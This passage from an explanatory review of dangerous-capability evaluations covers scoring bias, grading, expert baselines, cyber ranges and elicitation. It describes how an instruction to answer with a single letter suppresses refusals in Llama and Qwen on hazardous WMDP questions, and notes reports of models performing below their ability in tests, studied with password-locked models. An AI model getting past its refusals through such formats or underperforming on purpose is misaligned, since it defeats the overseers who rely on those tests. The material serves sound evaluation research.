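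*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models judged more negatively when they had to choose between two answers than when they could rate on a scale. Both studies are from 2025, and Song and colleagues tested models from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. Models leaned towards "no" in these studies but towards "vulnerable" when judging software, so no standard correction will fit every test. Testers have to measure the lean each time, which requires enough questions for each correct answer.

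### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Many models guess when they could answer "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that test scoring is partly to blame. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* points on average, and "I don't know" is worth zero. A model never gains by abstaining, so training models to do well on such tests will produce models that bluff. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, of which nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

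They propose telling the model in the question how sure it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average value of answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50 percent, a mistake costs one point. At 75 percent it costs three (the paper says two, apparently a slip), and at 90 percent it costs nine.

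Whether testers of dangerous capabilities should let a model abstain depends on what they want to find out. A model that assigns a 60 percent probability to a hazardous fact has learned something, which testers would miss if it abstained. Forcing a guess is therefore better for finding everything the model may have learned, but worse for estimating how much it would help a novice, who may be unable to tell a confident mistake from a right answer. Testers can do both by allowing abstention, reporting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and then asking again with abstention ruled out.

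Models differ greatly in how often they abstain. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Phi-4-mini gave that answer 1 percent of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 10 percent and DeepSeek-7B 42 percent. DeepSeek-7B got 14 percent of the questions right and 44 percent wrong, so when it answered yes or no, it was correct less than a quarter of the time, compared with about half for random guessing. Ignorance can't explain a result that far below chance, so something else must have gone wrong, either in how the model handled the format or in the scoring.

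Testers can also ask the model to state its confidence that a statement is true, from 0 to 100, and then check how often a true statement gets a higher number than a false one. A model that leans towards yes will give high numbers to both, but this doesn't affect the comparison. For the model in the worked example, the true statement would get the higher number about 70 percent of the time. This method works only if the model's numbers reflect its actual confidence. If it answers 95 to everything, testers get very little information.

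Another remedy is to ask about each statement and its opposite, and give credit only when the model accepts one and rejects the other. A model that always answers yes then scores zero. The method doubles the number of questions, and test writers must word the opposites carefully because a clumsy negation can reveal that it is the false statement.

### Refusals under a forced letter

Models can stop refusing when they have to answer with a letter. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, using two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each has about eight billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

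The researchers gave Llama and Qwen every WMDP question in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the model saw the four options and an instruction to reply with only a letter. The researchers counted a refusal when the model's most likely next token was not one of the four letters. For the open-ended format, they removed the options and reworded 830 questions that depended on them. Llama wrote ten replies to each question and Qwen wrote eight, and software counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". By this count, Llama refused in about 10 percent of its open-ended replies and Qwen in just over 1 percent.

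When they had to answer with a letter, both models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in at least six of its ten open-ended replies. Llama picked the right letter about as often on questions it usually refused as on questions it never refused, and Epifantsev and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between the models' accuracy and their refusals. A tester who looked only at the open-ended replies could not have known that Llama could pick the right answers to the questions it refused.

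A language model processes text in a series of layers. The researchers then used a tool called a tuned lens, which converts the activity at each layer into a prediction of the model's next word. When the models had to give a letter, the probability of the right one rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The probability of a word that would begin a refusal stayed near zero at every layer. In the open-ended format, that probability rose gradually from around layer 11.

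A separate measurement compared Llama's internal activity with the typical difference between prompts it refuses and prompts it answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with refusal and 0 is no match, the questions Llama usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form. The same questions scored less than 0.04 when Llama had to answer with a letter, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Plainly harmful requests scored 0.34, far above even the open-ended WMDP questions, which is unsurprising because the WMDP questions are about proxies.

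Epifantsev and colleagues tested whether choosing a letter interferes with refusing by switching off the ten attention heads in Llama that did most to produce the answer letters. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. The probability of the right letter fell from about 77 percent to 65 percent, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 1 percent to about 5 percent. Switching off other, randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect. The experiment is good evidence that choosing a letter and refusing compete to some extent. But the paper calls the fall in the right letter's probability a collapse, which is too strong because the model still usually favoured that letter.

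The instruction to answer with a letter caused the drop in refusals. The researchers took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly when forced to pick a letter, and they varied the instructions while always showing the options. Without the letter instruction, the probability of a refusal was about 50 percent. It was still between 34 and 52 percent when the prompt explained that this was a multiple-choice question with one correct option. Adding the instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 5 percent, and three different wordings had the same effect.

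Part of this result follows from how the researchers measured refusal. They used the probability that Llama's reply would begin with "I", as almost all its refusals do. An instruction to reply with A, B, C or D makes "I" less likely whether or not the model would otherwise have refused. The comparison of internal activity suggests that the way refusal was measured doesn't explain the whole result, but this comparison gave a clear result only in Llama.

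The evidence from Qwen is weak. Qwen refused so rarely that the comparison rested on only 67 questions, its internal activity barely matched refusal in either format, and switching off attention heads didn't bring its refusals back. The researchers had also turned off its reasoning mode. A larger model that reasons before answering might consider the possible harm and refuse to give even a letter. Other studies have found that forced choices weaken refusals in a wider range of models, but they didn't look at the causes.

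Searching for set phrases is a crude way to count refusals, because it can miss a polite refusal in unusual words or mistake a reply that apologises and then helps for a refusal. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study of other safety tests, used a language model to judge replies. Using a keyword search instead would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

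### How far format moves other safety scores

Gringras also compared formats directly by giving five models 220 questions from existing benchmarks, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. None of the questions tested hazardous knowledge. On most of the benchmarks, the format changed the average score by about 5 to 20 percentage points.

| What the benchmark tests | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
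|---|---|---|
| Not simply agreeing with the user's opinion | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

A fifth set, of ten questions about AI, showed a difference of only one point, but ten questions are too few to rule out a much larger effect.

The format also changed which model scored highest. On the questions about agreeing with the user, GPT-5.2 led the multiple-choice version with 57 percent, against 42 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 led the open-ended version with 75 percent, against 60 percent for GPT-5.2.

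Some of these gaps may come from the scoring. Software extracted the letters from the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge would make the open-ended answers look safer. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to the whole procedure and doesn't claim that the models' underlying behaviour changed. The study can't show the size or direction of the gap for biology or chemistry questions.

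### What a forced answer can establish

Forced answers can show that a model has knowledge if the model scores well above what guessing, a bias towards one answer and shortcuts could produce together. They are well suited to this because refusals hardly interfere. Epifantsev and colleagues' results on Llama are a good example, although the models could have picked some of the right letters by using shortcuts in WMDP's answer options.

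A forced yes-or-no answer can't establish that a user would get the knowledge. When Llama could reply freely, it refused some of these questions most of the time. Epifantsev and colleagues checked whether the open-ended replies were refusals but didn't report whether the other replies were correct, so Llama may have given wrong answers even to questions it never refused.

Models may also recognise an answer they would fail to produce. In Gringras's comparison, all five models scored 7 to 11 points lower on general knowledge when the answer options were removed. Some of that loss came from questions that referred to the missing options. When the models answered directly, leaving out three such questions reduced the average loss from 8.8 points to 6.0. The change of scorer may account for some of the rest.

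A forced answer also can't show that someone could use what the model knows. The tester has already chosen the question and listed the right answer among the options, while a novice would have to think of the question and wouldn't have a list containing the answer. A multiple-choice letter includes no explanation and no advice on what to do when something goes wrong.

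## Open-ended questions and practical tasks

An open-ended question has no answer options, so the model has to recall the answer instead of recognising it. A mechanic who picks "worn wheel bearing" from a list of four faults may only have ruled out the other three, but to name the fault from a description of the noise, he has to think of it himself. Blind guesses almost never succeed on open-ended questions, and the model can't use shortcuts that depend on the options, such as elimination.

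Models usually do worse when they have to answer without a list of options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, removed the options from two multiple-choice exams, neither of them about weapons. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, scores fell by more than 20 percent across the models, and the best model scored 60 percent. Small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o mini moved up in the ranking, while some open-weight models that had done well on multiple choice dropped. Chandak and colleagues think this is plausible because companies tune their commercial models for conversation.

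Many multiple-choice questions become too vague or have several right answers when their options are removed. After the researchers left these out, fewer than half of the two exams' questions remained, with a larger share of science and technical questions than before.

Removing the answer options can also make a test easier. SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test for use in several formats, and *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) notes that models did better on the open-ended version than on the multiple-response one. The likely reason is that the multiple-response version gives no partial credit.

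### Grading an open answer

The test's writers first write down what a correct answer contains. For short answers, they write a reference answer, such as "a worn wheel bearing". For longer answers, they write a rubric, which lists points and the marks for each. A grader then compares the model's reply with the reference or checks it against each point in the rubric. If the reply is "the bearing in the front hub has gone", the grader has to decide whether it means the same as the reference. A second grader can mark the same replies to show how much the result depends on the grader.

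Two graders will often agree by luck when most answers are right. Scott's π, the measure that Chandak and colleagues used, corrects for this:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each mark 80 percent of the answers as correct. If they picked those answers at random, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, of all the answers. If they agree on 90 percent, π is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. π is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

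Expert graders are slow and expensive, so testers often use another language model to grade replies. Chandak and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In the first, the model sees only the question and the reply. In the second, called answer matching, it also sees a reference answer and decides only whether the reply matches it. They tried both on mathematics problems, where software can check the answers exactly. Grades from DeepSeek-V3, a large model, had an agreement score (π) with the software's of 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference answer.

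Multiple-choice versions of the same problems had an agreement of only 0.26 with the software, mostly because the model being tested picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve unaided. Agreement was even lower, at 0.07, for the cloze format, which O'Brien and colleagues used to avoid shortcuts in WMDP. That figure may understate how well cloze tests measure factual knowledge, since a model can't work through a mathematics problem in that format.

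For the two exams in ordinary language, human graders marked the replies with the help of web search and calculators. Several model graders agreed with them about as well as the humans agreed with each other. But the human graders weren't experts in every subject and also relied on the reference answers, so the result shows that models can match replies to those answers, not that the answers are correct. It also applies only to questions with a single right answer. Long replies about biological risk need a rubric, and a model that can match short answers may still grade long replies poorly.

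### Long and fluent answers

A reply can earn marks without being useful. Suppose a rubric gives one mark for each of ten possible causes of a car's rattle. A mechanic who names only the actual cause gets one mark, while one who lists 20 causes may get eight, even though the owner would have 20 things to check. Test writers can limit this problem by deducting marks for wrong advice or by requiring a single final diagnosis.

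Fluent mistakes are a particular problem for graders that have no reference answer. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded exam replies without one, more than 80 percent of their errors came from accepting wrong replies. Chandak and colleagues suggest that this is related to models' general tendency to agree. They didn't measure the effect of length, or test whether a model could fool answer matching with vague replies or several answers at once. Until someone does, they recommend also publishing multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that excels only under a model grader.

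Evasive replies can cause the opposite error, making a model appear less capable than it is. When SecureBio tested models for OpenAI before release, the models regularly steered questions about potentially dangerous topics towards safer answers. A grader using a rubric would give such replies few marks, even if the model could have answered correctly.

### Open-ended biology tests and their expert baselines

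*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests OpenAI used before releasing its gpt-oss models. Some, such as ProtocolQA, require the model to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. ProtocolQA, originally a multiple-choice section of LAB-Bench, adds an error to each of a set of published protocols. OpenAI's version requires a short written answer, which GPT-4o grades. The expert baseline is 54 percent.

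OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench because the ProtocolQA protocols are online, so a model may already have been trained on them. Scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures that they had used and that could not be found online. They wrote three questions about each one, describing what happened after someone performed a step badly, often a step that depends on manual technique. OpenAI kept 52 protocols and had 12 other experts answer one question on each.

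A set of long-form questions written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific is closest to the actual threat. It covers the stages of a biological attack from the first idea to release, and a language model grades the replies against detailed rubrics. Experts score only about 20 percent. The released gpt-oss model scored zero because it refused every question. After further training removed the refusals, it scored higher than the experts, but it still did worse than them at finding errors in protocols.

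World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test, has 70 open questions graded with rubrics. They require expertise that few people have, such as knowledge of rare facts or the ability to predict an experimental result in an obscure field. Wallace and colleagues describe the test but give no expert score. A meaningful score would be hard to produce because most biologists are not experts in most of the topics.

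The expert baselines aren't comparable with one another, so a model that "beats the experts" may have beaten a very good expert, the typical expert, or the experts' consensus. The 54 percent on ProtocolQA is the 80th percentile, a score that about four in five experts didn't beat. On TroubleshootingBench, which had only 12 experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best expert's score. The 22 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test is an average. For a separate multiple-choice test, OpenAI used the answer that most experts chose, which was right 80 percent of the time.

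### Epoch AI's criticism

Anson Ho and Arden Berg, of the research institute Epoch AI, reviewed the published biology evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain biological or similar weapons. Ho and Berg wanted to know whether the evidence supported such a conclusion.

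Ho and Berg found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biology evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models had reached or passed expert level on nearly all the public question sets. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of these. They were less impressed by ProtocolQA, since an attacker could look up the correct version of a published protocol.

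The companies described most of their other tests too briefly for outsiders to judge. Anthropic, for instance, ran a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a weapon, and set one threshold for serious risk at five times the score of participants who had only the internet. Those participants scored 25 percent, so the threshold would be 125 percent, and Anthropic hadn't explained whether the scale went that high. Ho and Berg accept that companies should keep some details secret, but disclosing the scale's range wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. They add that companies have an incentive to test too little, and that four of the eight had published nothing about whether they had run biology evaluations.

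Ho and Berg's last criticism was that no company's tests answered the main arguments of sceptics, who think that manual skill and access to a laboratory are the real obstacles. They weren't sure how strong these arguments are, because experts don't seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and plenty of people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in adding safeguards because the tests couldn't rule this out.

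Anthropic has defended its decision on nearly the same grounds. It calls the safeguards precautionary and says that, as scores improved, it was no longer confident that the model was safe in this respect. That is a weaker claim than saying it had shown the model to be dangerous. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), published six months before Ho and Berg's review, is more critical of such tests. It recommends that policymakers support precise threat models and realistic experiments with proper controls, and that they neither rely on nor require assessments that lack rigour. The disagreement is mostly about what to do while the evidence is weak. If safeguards impose little burden and an attack could kill millions, a test that fails to rule out the danger may be reason enough to act, but it is a poor basis for a law that assumes the test measures risk.

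In some cases, companies have since published more about their tests. Ho and Berg noted that Meta had given almost no details of its tests of Llama 4. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a smaller coding model, lists its biology tests by type and acknowledges that they cover only knowledge and experimental design. Some of the tests are still private.

### Tasks that a program can check

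Practical tasks avoid much of the trouble with grading. The tester gives the model a job and some software tools, and the model works as an agent, which means it uses the result of each step to select the next. A program then checks the finished product. If the job is to write code, the program can run it to test whether it works, however fluently the model explains it.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to biology. The researchers, most of them at SecureBio, set out seven principles for such tests. A test should measure abilities that could help an attacker while revealing little sensitive information, and it should let models use tools as they would in practice. The tasks should be varied and correspond to successive steps on a path to harm. Scoring should be objective, preferably done by a program, and fast enough to keep up with new models. The test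 should also have a precisely described human baseline.

ABC-Bench has three kinds of task. In the first, the model designs short pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence. The second tests whether it could get a design past the safety screening that DNA suppliers do on orders. In the third, it writes a program for a laboratory robot that moves small amounts of liquid.

Liu and colleagues tested eight models ten times on each task. For comparison, they hired biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent experience and had programmed in Python for at least two years. These experts had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and could not use AI. Between nine and 13 of them completed each task, for a total of 175 hours of work.

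| | DNA design | Supplier screening | Robot program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, average | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%, refused over half | refused all | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | refused all | 73% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |

Liu and colleagues report that all the models outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, but this covers only the models that attempted each task. Three of the eight refused the screening task every time, even though the researchers had worded it to hide its purpose. The scores leave out refusals, so Opus 4.6's perfect score on DNA design comes from fewer than half of its attempts, and those may have been the easier ones. Models did best on tasks with well-documented methods and worst on the screening task, which has no published procedure.

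The experts could probably have done better with their usual tools. Biologists normally design DNA with specialised software or by hand, but the benchmark required them to write code, and some of their mistakes were programming errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend letting experts use their own tools in future. Until then, the comparison shows only that models are better than biologists at biology tasks set as programming problems, not that they are better at the biology itself.

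Designs earn partial credit for each requirement they meet, so an average score of 78 percent doesn't mean that 78 percent of the designs would work. Very few might work if most of them failed one essential requirement. For the same reason, multiplying the three scores wouldn't give a valid estimate of how often a model would complete all three steps.

The researchers also checked some of the output in a laboratory. They gave o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, the manufacturer's instructions for a standard DNA assembly kit and photographs of the robot, and had it write the robot's control program. A person told the model where the materials were, ran its code and passed back any error messages. The team sequenced the DNA from all three experiments and confirmed that it was correct. The model did better here than in the simulated task, probably because it kept receiving error messages until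 its code ran, whereas in the simulation it didn't always check its own work.

*The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025), a talk by one of the benchmark's authors, presents laboratory checks like this as confirmation that the abilities carry over to the real world. They are good evidence of this for routine robot work, but three successes are a small sample. A method that works only 40 percent of the time would have about a 6 percent chance of succeeding three times in a row. The experiments also used a commercial kit for an ordinary procedure and didn't check whether the models' answers to the two design tasks would work.

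### Cybersecurity, where the test resembles the act

Breaking into a test computer is much like breaking into a real one. The simplest practical tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text, called the flag. A program checks whether the text is right.

Meta's report gives results for four models on both a quiz and practical tasks. The quiz was a set of WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The practical tasks were 40 capture-the-flag challenges and ten practice machines that a model had to break into step by step.

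| Model | WMDP questions right | Challenges solved, of 40 | Steps completed on practice machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 53.7% |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 41.9% |

The model with the best quiz score solved the fewest challenges and the model with the worst score solved the most, but the gap between them was four challenges, which could easily be luck. Results on the practice machines follow the quiz scores fairly closely. None of the models took over a single machine, even though Meta told them what kinds of weakness to look for and gave them the answer whenever they failed a step. gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on a challenge instead of attempting it, which Meta interprets as a possible soft refusal.

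Meta attributes the low scores to the limits of frontier models, but these four models were well behind the leaders when the report came out in May 2026. A month earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had published much higher scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

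Capture-the-flag challenges test skills one at a time, but a real attack combines many. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network) in which a model has to carry out an entire attack. The range represents a company's network, and the attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In 2025, every model that Wallace and colleagues tested on OpenAI's separate ranges failed unless it received hints.

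Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in two of ten attempts. By May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview had also completed a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which it had failed to do in April.

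Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, so the rise from three to six could be luck. Even a real improvement of that size wouldn't require a large change in skill. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with a 96 percent chance of completing each step would finish about three times in ten, and one with a 98 percent chance would finish about five times in ten. This is a simplification, since actual failures probably cluster at a few hard steps.

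AISI cautions that its test range has no defenders and lacks some of the security software that companies often use. Models also aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, so they can keep trying things until something works without having to avoid detection. The same limits apply to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks without help once it has access, but that it is not yet clear whether it could attack well-defended ones. The institute plans to add active monitoring and defences to future ranges, partly because undefended ones will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

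That may happen quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* estimates that the length of the tasks that models can complete in its narrower tests had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend.

Unlike a multiple-choice biology quiz, a cyber range shows that a model can come up with its own answers and use them to complete a realistic attack, at least on an undefended network. Someone still has to direct the model and get it into the network. AISI's staff did both, so the range doesn't show whether a beginner could do the same, or whether more people would attempt attacks.

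## How much effort the tester puts into drawing out the model

A model can get different scores on the same test. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger open-weight model solves between 50 and 98 percent of the problems in the same mathematics competition, depending on how long it reasons and whether it has tools.

| Test | Low effort, no tools | High effort, no tools | High effort, tools |
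|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 50.4% | 92.5% | 97.9% |
| Very hard science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 67.1% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| Expert questions in many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam) | 5.2% | 14.9% | 19.0% |

The effect of extra effort varied widely across these tests, none of which is about weapons. Longer reasoning nearly doubled the mathematics score and nearly tripled the score on the expert questions, but it made no difference on one set of health conversations. A tester therefore can't work out the high-effort score from the low-effort score alone.

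Testers have several other ways to improve a model's performance. Clearer instructions can stop it from misreading the task. Worked examples placed before the real question show it what a good answer looks like. Tools such as a search engine or a command line let it look things up and try things out. The tester can also allow several attempts, have copies of the model criticise one another's work, or train the model further on similar problems. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to 20 times more computation would have.

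A tool only helps if the model uses it well. Wallace and colleagues let one of their models browse the web during capture-the-flag challenges. The model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent.

### Lower and upper bounds

If a model solves a problem without guessing, memorising the answer or finding it online, it has the ability to solve it. If it fails, the tester learns only that this much effort didn't produce a success. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. In its model card, OpenAI describes its capture-the-flag results as likely lower bounds because better tools or methods could raise them substantially. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, notes that people have drawn unsuspected abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*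 reports that the latest International AI Safety Report also points to evidence that some models perform below their ability in tests.

A low score is evidence of safety only if the tester can also argue that more effort wouldn't raise it much. Guidelines from METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, base this argument on the reasons for each failure.

Some failures are spurious, meaning that a small fix would remove them on almost any task. One example is a failure caused by a bug that cuts off part of the instructions. METR also counts refusals as spurious, because a little further training is likely to remove them. Testers should fix a spurious failure and run the task again, or count it as a success. A failure to grasp a difficult technical idea looks more like a real limit. Testers should try to overcome failures like that on a set of practice tasks, but let them stand in the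 final test. Other failures come from habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the model runs out of time. METR lets testers either correct these in the final test or work on them beforehand and accept any failures that remain.

Under METR's guidelines, testers must then explain every failure that remains. They must declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover any improvement that more effort might bring. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat their score. METR also treats it as a warning sign if discarding or repeating attempts has lowered the score, since a developer that wants its model to look safe has a reason to do this.

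Testers can check their methods on a model with a hidden ability. Researchers train the model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, and testers who don't have the password try to draw out the ability. The difference between their best score and the score with the password shows how much they missed. If they miss a lot, their failure to find an ability in another model is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Success tells them less, because an ability hidden on purpose may be easier to recover than one nobody knows about.

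When METR published its guidelines, it hadn't yet used them in a full evaluation, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### When effort inflates the score

Effort can also make a score too high. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50 percent with each prompt. Luck alone moves each score by about five points. If the luck is independent from prompt to prompt, the best of the 20 scores will be about 59 percent on average. A tester who reports only that score will overstate the model's ability.

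The most recent guidance on this problem is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI testing bodies, including those of the UK, the United States and the European Union. The guidance advises testers to split the questions into three sets. They use two to five questions to get a feel for the model's behaviour, 70 to 80 percent to choose the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final score. The guidance describes failing to keep these sets apart as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

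Setting aside questions for the final score is difficult when a test is small. The version of OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench that experts also answered has 52 questions, so setting aside 20 to 30 percent would leave 10 to 16 for the final score, and a single question would move that score by six to ten percentage points. The guidance treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of questions in each set matters more.

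Testers should also record how much reasoning they allowed the model, whether safeguards were on, and which company hosted the model, because hosts sometimes run a compressed version that performs worse. With these details, a reader can judge how hard the tester tried. But the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it sets no standard for how much effort is needed before a low score is reassuring.

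### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem each time it tries. The chance that it fails once is 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power of *k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A model that usually fails can therefore look very capable if the tester counts a problem as solved whenever any attempt succeeds. Testers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, and OpenAI reports it for 12 attempts in its capture-the-flag tests.

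Attempts are rarely independent. A model that always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others scores 10 percent whether it gets one attempt or ten. Wallace and colleagues allow for this by replacing *k* in the formula with *k* to the power of α, where a lower α means that the attempts resemble one another more. If α is 0.5, ten attempts are equivalent to about three independent ones, and a model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt has a 28 percent chance of succeeding at least once, instead of 65 percent.

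They fitted this curve to their results on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of them. They call the estimate naive, but it indicates the rough scale. Someone searching public source code for flaws could run hundreds of attempts in private, but that many on a live system would probably attract attention.

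The formula also shows that repeated failures don't rule out later success. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each of its cyber-range tests, and no model succeeded without hints. A model with a true success rate of 9.5 percent would still fail 30 times in a row about one time in 20. An attacker who could let that model try ten times would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

### Who picks the right attempt

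Ten attempts help only someone who can tell which answer is right. In a test, the scoring program or the grader picks it out. A user who can't recognise the right answer gains little from having it among the ten.

A tester can report the best attempt, the average attempt or the attempt that a user would choose. In the example with a 10 percent chance per attempt, the best of ten is right 65 percent of the time and the average attempt 10 percent. The figure for the user's choice depends on how well the user can recognise a right answer. An expert who always recognises one gets 65 percent, while someone who picks at random gets 10 percent. A novice who picks a right answer three times in ten when the ten attempts include one gets about 20 percent. If the wrong answers sound more convincing than the right one, the novice may do worse than by picking at random.

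Only a trial with real users can measure the choices they make. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models often did worse than the models did alone. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's abilities to different kinds of attackers, who vary in their computing power and in their skill at writing prompts and judging answers.

A novice could instead ask the model the same question many times and take the most common answer. This works only if the right answer is the most common. If the model gives the right answer 10 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time, more attempts will make the novice surer of the wrong one. Wallace and colleagues tried this method on a multiple-choice biology test and found no improvement.

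In cybersecurity, a computer can often check whether an exploit works, so even a beginner can keep the attempt that succeeds. In biology, a user may have to carry out an experiment to find out whether advice is wrong, which can take weeks and use up materials. A model's best result from many attempts is therefore a more realistic measure for computer attacks than for laboratory work.

### With safeguards, without refusals, or further trained

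The tester must also choose which version of the model to test. Testing the product that people use, with all its safeguards, shows what an ordinary user could get today. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) calls for more testing of such products, since people use applications built on models and rarely the bare model. A product can be less helpful than its underlying model if filters block answers, or more helpful if a search tool improves them.

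To find out what someone could get from a model if its safeguards failed, testers use a version that does not refuse requests. This is the fairest test of the model's existing knowledge and abilities.

Testing a version with further training in biology or cybersecurity shows what a skilled group could turn the model into. This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw the weights or add protections once people have downloaded them. It would also matter if someone stole a closed model's weights.

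Counting refusals as wrong answers mixes up ability and willingness. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the others right, its score is

(1 − r) × a

A model that refuses 90 percent of the questions and answers 60 percent of the rest correctly will score 6 percent, the same as a model that never refuses but knows only 6 percent of the answers. Without refusals, the first model would score about 60 percent, assuming it hadn't refused mainly the harder questions. Refusals, rather than a lack of knowledge, also explain gpt-oss's score of zero on OpenAI's long-form biology questions.

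Testers can avoid this confusion without forcing the model to answer. They can report the refusal rate separately from the accuracy on answered questions, then test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. METR's advice to treat refusals as spurious makes sense for measuring ability, but in a test of the finished product, a refusal may mean the safeguards are working as intended.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

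OpenAI tested all three kinds of model before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a technically skilled group that had millions of dollars' worth of computing power but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They compared the released model, a version without refusals, and versions trained further in biology or cybersecurity. They also compared these with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

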